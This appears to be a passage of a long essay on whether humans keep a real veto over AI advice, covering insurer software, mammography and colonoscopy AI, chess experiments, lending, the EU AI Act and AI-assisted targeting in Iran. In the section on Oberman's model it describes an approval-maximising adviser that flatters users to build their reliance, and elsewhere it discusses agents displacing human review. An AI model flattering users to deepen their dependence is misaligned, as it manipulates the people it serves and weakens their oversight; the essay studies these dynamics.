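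The case was still far from a verdict in August 2026. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed on 17 August, opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence and notes that expert reports and motions for class certification were still due. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set 14 September as the first of these deadlines. Class certification would let the named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a much larger group of patients.

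Competition could be a reason for such a target. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount for each member, so an insurer that pays for fewer days of care has more left for profit, or for lower premiums and extra benefits that attract members. A separate lawsuit accuses Humana, one of UnitedHealth's main rivals, of using the same software. An insurer that lets its clinicians extend stays has higher costs than one that keeps them short.

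Regulators can limit that advantage by setting the same rule for everyone. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told these insurers they may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but the prediction alone can't justify ending the patient's care. Like the European ruling on credit scores, the guidance leaves open how closely staff may follow the prediction once they have also looked at the patient's file.

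### Paying for the tool before it worked

Paying doctors to use an advisory system can spread it even if following its advice does little good. Computer-aided detection for mammography is the standard example. After a radiologist had read a breast X-ray, the software marked suspicious areas, and the radiologist looked again and decided what to do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such product in 1998. Medicare began paying extra for its use in the early 2000s, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

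Later evidence from ordinary practice was disappointing. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The share of cancers they detected did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

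Early adopters might have needed time to learn the software, and digital images were replacing film. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) therefore studied more recent digital mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software to about 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and cleared healthy women about equally often. Women and clinics were not randomly assigned, so the software may not have caused the small difference in cancers found, but the study would probably have detected a large benefit.

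A clinic collected the extra fee whether its radiologists accepted the software's marks or dismissed them all. The fee therefore put pressure on clinics to adopt the software but not on radiologists to follow it. A clinic that did not buy the software gave up income its competitors received, even if its radiologists read mammograms just as well. The software's advice was no better than the radiologists' own judgment, so the argument's first premise was false here, but competition could still have helped the software spread.

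Today's mammography AI is much better, so this history is a poor guide to its accuracy. The history is still a good reason not to treat wide adoption as evidence that the advice works or that clinicians follow it.

### Whether a clinician can check the advice

In American law, whether the FDA regulates clinical decision software depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software does not count as a medical device, and so does not need FDA review, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces. It must work with medical information about a patient or with general medical knowledge, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

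Computer-aided mammography fails the first condition because it analyses images, so it needs FDA review no matter how well a radiologist can check its marks. A program that recommends an antibiotic might qualify if it shows which symptoms, test results and guidelines led to the recommendation. One that displays a risk score without explaining it would probably fail the fourth condition. The loan officers who receive only a credit score have the same problem, but no comparable rule protects them.

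In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned about automation bias and took a strict view of software for urgent decisions, since a clinician with no time to review the reasons is likely to rely on the recommendation. It also favoured software that offered several options. The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026, saying it would generally not enforce the device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate.

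The fourth condition gives developers a commercial reason to show their software's reasoning, because a product that qualifies can reach the market without the expense of FDA review. Competitive pressure therefore supports a real veto here, but only partly. The test covers only what the software allows a clinician to review, and a hospital can still give the clinician so many patients that there is no time to review it.

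## How people lose the ability to disagree

*Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2012), tells the story of the Whispering Earring, whose advice is always better than its wearer's judgement. Its first whisper is "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, it never repeats the advice. It advises her on major decisions at first, then on what to have for breakfast, and finally on how far to contract each muscle, by which time she obeys by reflex.

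The earring recommends whatever will make the wearer happiest. None of the 274 wearers on record regretted following its advice, and those who disobeyed it always regretted it. Most became rich and well loved. But the priests who prepared their bodies for burial found that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, had wasted away.

The wearer can take the earring off whenever she likes, so she keeps her right to refuse, but she loses the separate judgement that a real veto requires. *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this may not be a loss. Its argument implies that she has survived, with better equipment, if she still has her goals, her memories and her love for her family. The essay describes the earring as similar to the stimulants its author takes for attention deficit hyperactivity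 disorder, treating both as help with doing what one already wants to do.

One reader replied that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied an engine's moves, "he will win more games, but he will play less chess". In 2012, Scott Alexander answered a similar defence of the earring by asking whether the reader would swallow a worm that ate their brain and then lived the same life for them, but better.

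Because the earring is never wrong, this dispute is about whether making one's own decisions matters for its own sake. Real advice is sometimes wrong, and people who have lost their independent judgement can no longer notice the errors. That matters even to someone who cares only about results.

People in the story keep wearing the earring out of habit and because it gives good results, not to keep up with rivals. In real life, too, people's ability to reject advice can weaken without competition. They may check less, lose the skill they need to disagree, or find disagreeing with a machine uncomfortable. Competition most clearly speeds up the first two, because time spent on checking and practice can put people behind their rivals.

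### A model of growing reliance

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a simple mathematical model of how reliance grows. A share ε of a person's behaviour follows the advice, and the rest is what the person would have done anyway. From one round of advice to the next, the share changes as follows:

ε(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)ε(*t*) + η(1 − ε(*t*)).

Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η measures how strongly the adviser's messages build new reliance. New reliance can come only from behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so η multiplies 1 − ε.

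Suppose η is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and the person starts by ignoring the advice. After one round ε is 0.20. After two it is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.35, and after three it is about 0.46. Over many rounds ε approaches η/(η + δ), or 0.8, where the person gains and loses 0.04 of reliance each round.

With these numbers, reliance grows much faster than it fades. It passes 0.4 in the third round. If reliance reached 0.8 and the adviser then stopped building it, reliance would take 14 rounds to drop below 0.4 again.

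Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows them turn by turn and could not work out the route alone, although the driver's goals have not changed.

Oberman also asks when an adviser would deliberately build reliance. Suppose its developers reward it for the user's approval in each round. Each time, it can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that flatters the user and builds reliance. Users who already rely on the adviser question it less, so they rate the same answer more highly.

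In Oberman's numerical example, a flattering message loses 0.1 of approval immediately. Sent in the first round, it raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade in this example, but the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. In a session of *n* rounds, the flattering message therefore earns back

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹).

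In 15 rounds this comes to about 0.097, less than the 0.1 the adviser lost, and in 16 rounds it comes to about 0.102. An adviser that maximises approval will therefore never build reliance in a 15-round session but will in a 16-round one. If the relationship had no end, the adviser would build reliance for the first 64 rounds, until the person followed the advice about 47% of the time. The figures depend on invented inputs, but the general result is that building reliance loses the adviser some approval at first and can gain it more than that later if the relationship lasts long enough.

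The model has one adviser and no rivals, so it can't show how much competition would speed this up. It does suggest that competition could matter if it kept a firm too busy to let its staff work unaided, because their reliance would then have less chance to fade. In the first example, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 would raise the eventual level of reliance from 80% to 95%.

Oberman also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan. A driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead, and then choose a third route. Jon Edwards used chess engines somewhat like this when he had them test his ideas. Such people can pay attention to advice without obeying it.

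### Which safeguards limit the loss

Oberman shows that a pre-launch finding that people seldom follow a system's advice doesn't guarantee that this will stay true, because the system's messages change how often people follow its advice. Checking each message doesn't help either, since a message can make a person rely on the system more even when it recommends what they would have done anyway.

A limit on how often a person follows the advice protects their future choices if the adviser cannot change that limit. In Oberman's simplest example, someone who follows the advice a fraction ε of the time can still guarantee themselves a fraction 1 − ε of what they could achieve alone. Capping ε at 0.2 would therefore preserve 80% of it, whatever the adviser said.

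The cap can't reverse harm that has already happened. Suppose one wrong step is irreversible and the adviser recommends it in every round. Even if the person has only a 5% chance of following the advice in each round, the chance that they take the step within 50 rounds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Regularly resetting the relationship removes the adviser's reason to build reliance. In the numerical example, a reset every 15 rounds would end each session before the adviser could gain as much from a flattering message as it lost by sending it. But the reset has to return the person's reliance to zero, and wiping an assistant's memory would not do that, because the user's habits would remain. A reset also gives little protection to people who trust the adviser from the start, and it can't restore a lost skill, though the model doesn't include skill loss.

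An adviser's good intentions don't solve the problem either. Drawing on Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, Oberman argues that an adviser that always recommended what a person was already going to do would cause no harm, but a person who had come to rely on it could not resist if it changed.

### Handing decisions to a chatbot

Some evidence from real conversations fits Oberman's assumption that reliance and approval go together. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to hand over decisions that should reflect their own values.

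Severe cases were rare. Even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They were more frequent in personal matters such as relationships. Some users asked Claude for romantic messages across 50 to more than 100 exchanges in a single conversation. Claude gave them the exact words and told them when to send each message, and the users appeared to copy the messages with little or no change. A few people later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

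Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. An AI company that trained its models on such ratings could therefore unintentionally reward them for taking over users' decisions. However, the ratings don't show that reliance caused the approval, because users may have liked getting what they asked for.

The share of rated conversations with these risks also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Users may have come to trust AI more, or different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings.

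Not all deference or loss of skill is harmful. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is just as able to live by their own values. Only some skills matter for a veto. A loan officer needs to be able to tell when a credit score is wrong, but can safely forget how to calculate one by hand.

Most of the worrying conversations were about private life, where few people face a rival who follows AI advice more closely, so they are good evidence that people hand over decisions without competitive pressure. Sharma and colleagues predict that workers will have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI acting alone. If the people in those teams have stopped using their own judgement but the teams still win, a growing share of important work could stop reflecting what anyone values. Their conversation data can't test this forecast.

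### Checking less

People who check advice find fewer errors per hour as the advice improves. Suppose a loan officer takes 20 minutes to check a recommendation and catches every mistake. The officer spends an average of 3 hours and 20 minutes per mistake caught if the system is wrong about one file in 10, and more than 33 hours if it is wrong about one in 100. Even at a bank with no rivals, the officer would therefore have reason to check less as the system improves. Automation bias can reduce checking further, even when checking is worthwhile.

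Competition adds to this when a rival skips the checks, which saves wages and lets it approve loans the same afternoon. The bank that checks can survive if a mistake costs more than 33 hours of an officer's time, but if mistakes cost less than that, it has an expense that its rivals avoid.

An experiment with chess players shows that even correct advice can reduce people's attention. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes the study by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues of about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. Everyone played full games. In some, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only alerted them to the moment, and in the rest they had no help.

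Players who saw the best move played better at that moment, but in the moves that followed they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. One participant said, "I got lazy." Players who received only a warning improved less at the critical moment, but they thought harder and also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none.

The warning alone gave stronger players over 70% of the benefit of seeing the move, while weaker players gained less from it. A bank with experienced officers might therefore benefit from a system that flags unusual files without recommending a decision, because the officers would still have to form their own judgement.

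Competition makes that design harder to choose. A warning takes longer to act on than a recommendation, and it helps less with the decision at hand, especially when staff are inexperienced. The harm in the chess games also appeared only after the help stopped. A bank that has a score for every applicant never sees its officers work without one, so its results would show the benefit of the recommendations but not the loss of attention, which would matter on applications where the score was wrong.

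Clinicians with alert fatigue also check advice less, but they tend to dismiss it rather than follow it. In both cases, the content of the advice affects the decision less than it should.

### Losing the skill

Someone who has merely stopped checking an AI's advice can start again, unless they have lost the skill to do so. The best-known evidence of this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. A doctor who can't find adenomas unaided will have trouble noticing the ones the AI has missed.

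In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

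The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after adjustment for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

AI may not have caused the fall in the detection rate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

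Eye-tracking research makes a change of habit plausible. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite a study in which doctors looked at less of the image when AI was on. They suggest that doctors wait for the AI's markings instead of searching for themselves.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

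| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After they stopped using it, their detection rate was no different from before they started, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Experienced doctors' rates didn't change significantly at any stage. But AI hadn't helped them, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

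Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may wear off after doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital preparing for a computer failure, but less so one relying on the veto, which doctors need while they are using the AI.

The evidence for lost skill remains thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it only in the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues say they designed that study to generate hypotheses and want trials that can test them.

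If the effect is real, it could also make AI look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 8 percentage points on average. They warn that doctors in such trials may do worse without AI because they have got used to having it. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients unaided and 36% with AI. If their unaided rate then falls to 22% and their rate with AI stays the same, the AI's advantage grows from 8 points to 14, although the AI has not improved. The premise that AI advice beats unaided human judgement can therefore become truer because people have got worse.

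In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people naturally practise a task less when a machine does it reliably, and that this can free their attention for other work. A doctor might spend less effort spotting growths and more on seeing every part of the bowel. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI, and schedule regular practice without it.

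Competition makes it harder for clinics to keep up that practice. If AI really adds 8 percentage points to the detection rate, a clinic that switched it off one day in five would miss adenomas in about 1.6 more patients per 100 than a clinic that always used it. Practising on simulated cases would avoid these misses, but would still take doctors away from paying patients. A clinic without rivals has the same problems, but it doesn't lose patients to a clinic that has stopped practising. Doctors can lose skill without competition too. None of these studies compared clinics under strong and weak competitive pressure, so the size of any extra effect from competition is unknown.

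### Feeling unable to disagree

People can also follow advice they know is wrong. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, ran four studies with 1,445 crowd-workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The workers classified images, which they could do perfectly without help, but many gave a wrong answer when an AI recommended it.

Liel and Zalmanson modelled the studies on research into social conformity, in which people give an obviously wrong answer because others in the group have given it. They found that discomfort at disagreeing with the AI explained only part of the workers' behaviour. Some workers may just have wanted to save effort.

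More training in spotting errors would do little for people like these, because they already have the skill. A bank would have to make disagreement feel normal, for instance by having managers praise well-argued overrides in front of other staff. It could also ask officers to record their own decision before they see the score, so that conforming would mean abandoning a written judgement.

The workers in these studies faced no pressure from rival firms, so this kind of conformity can arise even without competition. At work, the fear of blame can reinforce it. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence, told the Science Media Centre that experts might agree with an AI because they would have to defend overruling it if they turned out to be wrong. Competition can add to that fear when a firm's rivals all follow the same advice, because an officer who disagrees risks being the only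 one who is wrong.

Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions would have large real-life effects. A bank officer who has just interviewed an applicant may therefore find it easier to reject a score than an officer who sees only a file number. But interviews take time, and a bank that drops them to process applications faster than its rivals may also give its officers one less reason to speak up.

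## Whether advice-only use can last

A bank whose officers never disagree with the score may question whether to keep paying them to review it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that competition pushes firms to remove such people and let the AI act, which would make Karnofsky's proposal to keep AI as a tool unstable. Gwern thinks agents will outcompete tools because they don't have to wait for a person and they learn more by acting.

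### The price of waiting for approval

The argument about waiting rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a decision takes 100 minutes, of which a person's review takes 20 and everything else takes 80. Software that does everything else ten times as fast cuts the total to 28 minutes, so the whole process runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time at all, the review would still take 20 minutes, so the process can become at most five times as fast. In general, if review takes a share *r* of the original time and the rest becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

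1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*),

which approaches 1/*r* as *s* grows. Gwern gives the example of a trading program in which a human overseer accounts for half of the delay. The program can then never run more than twice as fast as it does now, however good the software becomes.

The temptation to remove the reviewer also grows as the AI improves. At the start, dropping the review would cut the time from 100 minutes to 80, making the process 1.25 times as fast. Once software has cut everything else to 8 minutes, dropping the review would cut the time from 28 minutes to 8, making it 3.5 times as fast. A firm might accept somewhat worse decisions to gain that much speed.

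But Amdahl's law is about delay, and delay matters much more in some businesses than in others. A bank with ten reviewers can decide ten times as many applications a day as it could with one, although each applicant still waits for the 20-minute review. An applicant who expects an answer tomorrow won't go to another bank over a 20-minute wait, and a correspondence chess player with 50 days for ten moves gains nothing by skipping the check. A trader competing for a price that lasts a few milliseconds can't have a person approve each order. At that speed, people may be unable to step in when something goes wrong. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

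Gwern adds that people also make mistakes, so past a certain point they introduce more errors than they correct. In computer-assisted chess, players eventually lost games by clicking on the wrong square. Gwern also cites airline accidents, most of which now result from human error. This doesn't show that aircraft would be safer without pilots, because it leaves out the crashes that pilots prevented.

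Gwern argues that a program learns faster when it can choose its own examples. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will usually learn more from another cat than from another dog. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, began by predicting the moves of human players and became superhuman only after it played against itself. Gwern also points out that an agent can always behave like a tool by only giving advice, so with enough data, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

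An AI's need to learn by acting threatens the human veto much less than delay does. A program can practise on its own and then only advise people, as the self-taught chess engine Leela does. A loan system could choose which documents to ask for while an officer still made the decision. Some knowledge comes only from acting. For example, a bank can't observe whether applicants just below its standard would repay unless it lends to some of them, but an officer could approve a few at random.

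### Barak's reply

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people need not approve everything an agent does. He thinks of tools and agents more as specialised for different jobs than as competitors. When he replied to Gwern, developers used nearly all their computing power to train a large model to predict text from a fixed collection, and very little to turn it into a chatbot. In his view, large predictive models without agency would do most of the intellectual work, and agents would be light additions for the jobs that needed them.

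Developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, so those proportions are out of date. Barak may still be right that much of a system's ability comes from prediction. But if turning a predictor into an agent takes little extra computing, a rival can do it cheaply, which was roughly Tallinn's point about the "master" program. Specialisation is a good reason to expect advisory systems to go on existing, but it gives a firm little reason to have a person decide whether to act on their advice.

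### Software and slower trades

Gwern's prediction has held up best in software. Early coding assistants suggested the next few lines, and a programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. Agents in 2026 plan a change, edit the files, run the tests and fix what fails, often completing work that would take a skilled person a day or more. If a programmer insisted on approving every edit, the approvals would limit the overall speed, as the 20 minutes do in the Amdahl calculation.

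However, software suits agents unusually well because tests catch many mistakes within seconds, and a developer can work on a copy and undo a bad change. Many teams also still have a person approve the finished work before customers get it. That person now accepts or rejects whole results instead of single edits, much as Renaissance's staff left individual trades alone but sometimes cut the fund's total risk. This veto is real only if the reviewer has time to read the code, which may be difficult when somebody else's agent can write a day's worth in an hour.

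So far, agents have replaced step-by-step approval mainly where mistakes are easy to detect and reverse. Banks and clinics have neither advantage. A bad loan can take months to default, and a doctor can't undo a dose that has already harmed the patient. People still approve each decision at the Chinese lender that brought its loan officers back, and at Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Gwern acknowledges that unusual situations, legal rules, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together could slow or stop the spread of agents.

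### Someone to blame

Some firms keep a reviewer who hardly ever objects. One reason can be legal, since the SCHUFA ruling made it riskier for European lenders to decide by score alone. Another is that a reviewer can use soft information, as at the Chinese lender.

A less respectable reason is that a firm may want someone to hold responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that protects the passengers by crumpling in a crash. The human operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, despite having had little control over what happened. Elish's examples include two accidents in which much of the blame fell on the people at the controls. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a misleading indicator light helped confuse the operators. On Air France Flight 447, which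 crashed in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to work out what was wrong.

A loan officer who must sign 80 files a day but has time to examine only some of them is in a similar position. A firm that keeps the officer mainly to take the blame has no commercial need for the officer's veto over the AI's advice to be effective, and may prefer an officer who signs quickly. The veto would be more effective if the manager who set the workload were also held responsible.

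### Advice with a banker's name on it

Customers may also trust advice more if a person has approved it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. Their neural network, trained on about a million past loans, correctly predicted whether a borrower would default 73% of the time.

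In September 2021, 27 of the bank's advisers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's estimate of the risk. They had the final say on whether to recommend the investment. The researchers paid the advisers for correct recommendations. They also hid the AI's own recommendation so the advisers couldn't copy it.

Seeing the AI's estimate moved the bankers closer to it, but their final recommendations still differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. They were right about 3 percentage points less often than the AI alone. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the study was also small enough to miss a modest loss of accuracy. It was a hard test of the bankers' usefulness, because they saw only the same seven facts about each loan as the AI and never met the borrower, so they had no soft information to draw on.

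The results for customers were quite different. At two branches that autumn, Yang and colleagues gave each customer 100 euros to invest or keep for each of ten loans, and a lottery decided whose choices would actually pay out. Customers decided once before receiving advice and once after. Their final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with AI than when it came from AI alone. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers followed the banker with AI in 79% of decisions and the AI alone in 68%.

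Another group received the joint advice with no mention of AI and followed it about as often as those who knew about both. So customers don't seem to have reasoned that two advisers are better than one. A later online experiment suggested that they felt more emotional trust in a human adviser. The difference in the branches was largest for the riskier loans. Customers who had a banker's advice also earned more, because the advice was right on seven of the ten loans and they followed it more closely.

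A bank therefore has a competitive reason to keep its advisers even if they don't make the advice more accurate. Vanguard, an investment company, already distinguishes itself from an automated rival by offering clients access to human experts. This kind of customer preference could make the argument's fifth premise false, because it offsets the cost of keeping a person. But the customers in this experiment were responding to the banker's presence. They could not see whether the banker had used independent judgement, and a banker who approved every AI recommendation without reading it might have reassured them just as well. If the AI's advice had been bad, that reassurance would have cost them money, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

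### A legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include scoring individuals for credit and choosing among job applicants. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any given case, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

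None of this is binding yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects some of the conditions for a real veto. It covers what an overseer can understand and which controls the overseer can use. It doesn't set a minimum time for each case or stop a bank from cutting the bonus of an officer who overrides the AI's score.

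Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has a more basic objection to rules of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The rules can then make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when the algorithm fails. Green would instead require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that evidence.

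Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which is good evidence for Green's view. But the loan evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons improved on it, which is evidence against that view.

Keeping the rules also has practical advantages. They apply equally to rival lenders, and a regulator can enforce them when a bank hands an officer 80 files a day. Without them, banks would have less reason to keep even the officers who do catch errors. Green's objection is strongest against a rule that a signature alone can satisfy. A better rule would keep the human decision-maker and also require the evidence Green demands. For instance, lenders could be required to show that their officers catch a set share of planted errors at their normal workload.

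### A thousand targets in a day

The AI Act exempts military systems, even though military rivalry can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Gwern pointed to signs that operational pressure was reducing human oversight of American drones to a formality. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a much larger test. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and identify targets. With its help, they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

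That is one target every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer to decide on each one. Air strikes are typically planned two days ahead, according to Hvylya, and many officers can review targets at once. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours a day for two days could spend about 29 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while two reviewers could spend about three minutes.

An opinion piece in Rudaw reports Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, as saying that targeting a thousand sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and took one person two weeks in 2026. Working 12 hours a day, that person would have about ten minutes per target. However, Sankar had a product to promote, and other people may have reviewed the resulting list.

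*AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said a human always makes the final decision on what to strike. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. Both men could be right, because Cooper was describing formal authority and Feldstein was describing the time available to use it.

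The hardest case is the strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children, on the first day of the war. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and blamed human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blames human error. Lawfare blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, whether or not it included AI.

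In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI in the strike on an Iranian school, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article hostile to the administration. By that account, the causes were old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Staff had reportedly spent hours building and vetting target lists before Maven reduced the work to minutes. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets independently, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

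These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but that person could still have lacked what they needed to refuse. The Decoder reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but nobody read the note because the military's systems didn't exchange data. In Bloomberg's account, some staff expected Maven to flag the outdated intelligence, while Palantir considered the data the military's responsibility. This closely resembles the gap between programmers and commanders that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned about.

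Staff cuts made a separate check less likely. The regional command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site, according to Erfan's summary. ProPublica also reports that the Pentagon had ended its civilian protection work before the war.

Calling the human control in this war real would require knowing how many people reviewed each target, how long they took, and whether they looked at anything besides Maven's own display. It would also require knowing how many recommendations they rejected and why, and what happened to any officer who held up a strike. No official account gives this information. The Minab strike shows that the review failed once, with terrible results, but not how well it worked on the other thousand targets.

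It is also unclear how much of the hurry came from rivalry. In some tasks speed plainly matters. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an American air force officer, reports that warnings of threats now reach pilots in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. But a building on a prepared target list does not move, so an officer has time to check a recent photograph. The United States set the opening pace itself, against a much weaker opponent, and chose to cut civilian protection. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). By September, with the fighting still going on, the command had strengthened its review of planned targets, so it could evidently do more checking than it had done in February. An army facing an equally fast enemy might not have that choice.

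### Repairing the veto

The simplest way to protect a person's separate judgement is to record it before the AI gives its own. The savings bank's advisers did this, and so do radiologists who first read a scan without AI. This helps only if the person has an independent basis for judging. An officer at Minab who looked up the site in the same outdated database would have written down the same wrong answer. A firm that can't afford to record these judgements for every case could do so for a random sample, and would at least learn how well its staff decide alone.

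If an officer costs the bank 40 an hour, a 20-minute review adds about 13 to the cost of a loan. In the earlier example a default lost the bank 500, so review pays for itself if it prevents at least one default in every 37 loans without turning away good borrowers. That gets harder as the score improves. Review would stay worthwhile for longer if officers concentrated on files where they are likely to have information the score leaves out, such as those of applicants who have just changed jobs.

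A firm can also stop penalising reasoned overrides. It can ask officers for a sentence of explanation whichever way they decide, instead of requiring a form only for overrides, so that both choices carry the same burden. In court, telling jurors how often the AI is wrong can lower the penalty for doctors who overrode it. These measures don't protect the firm, which still loses money if its officers' overrides are worse than the advice.

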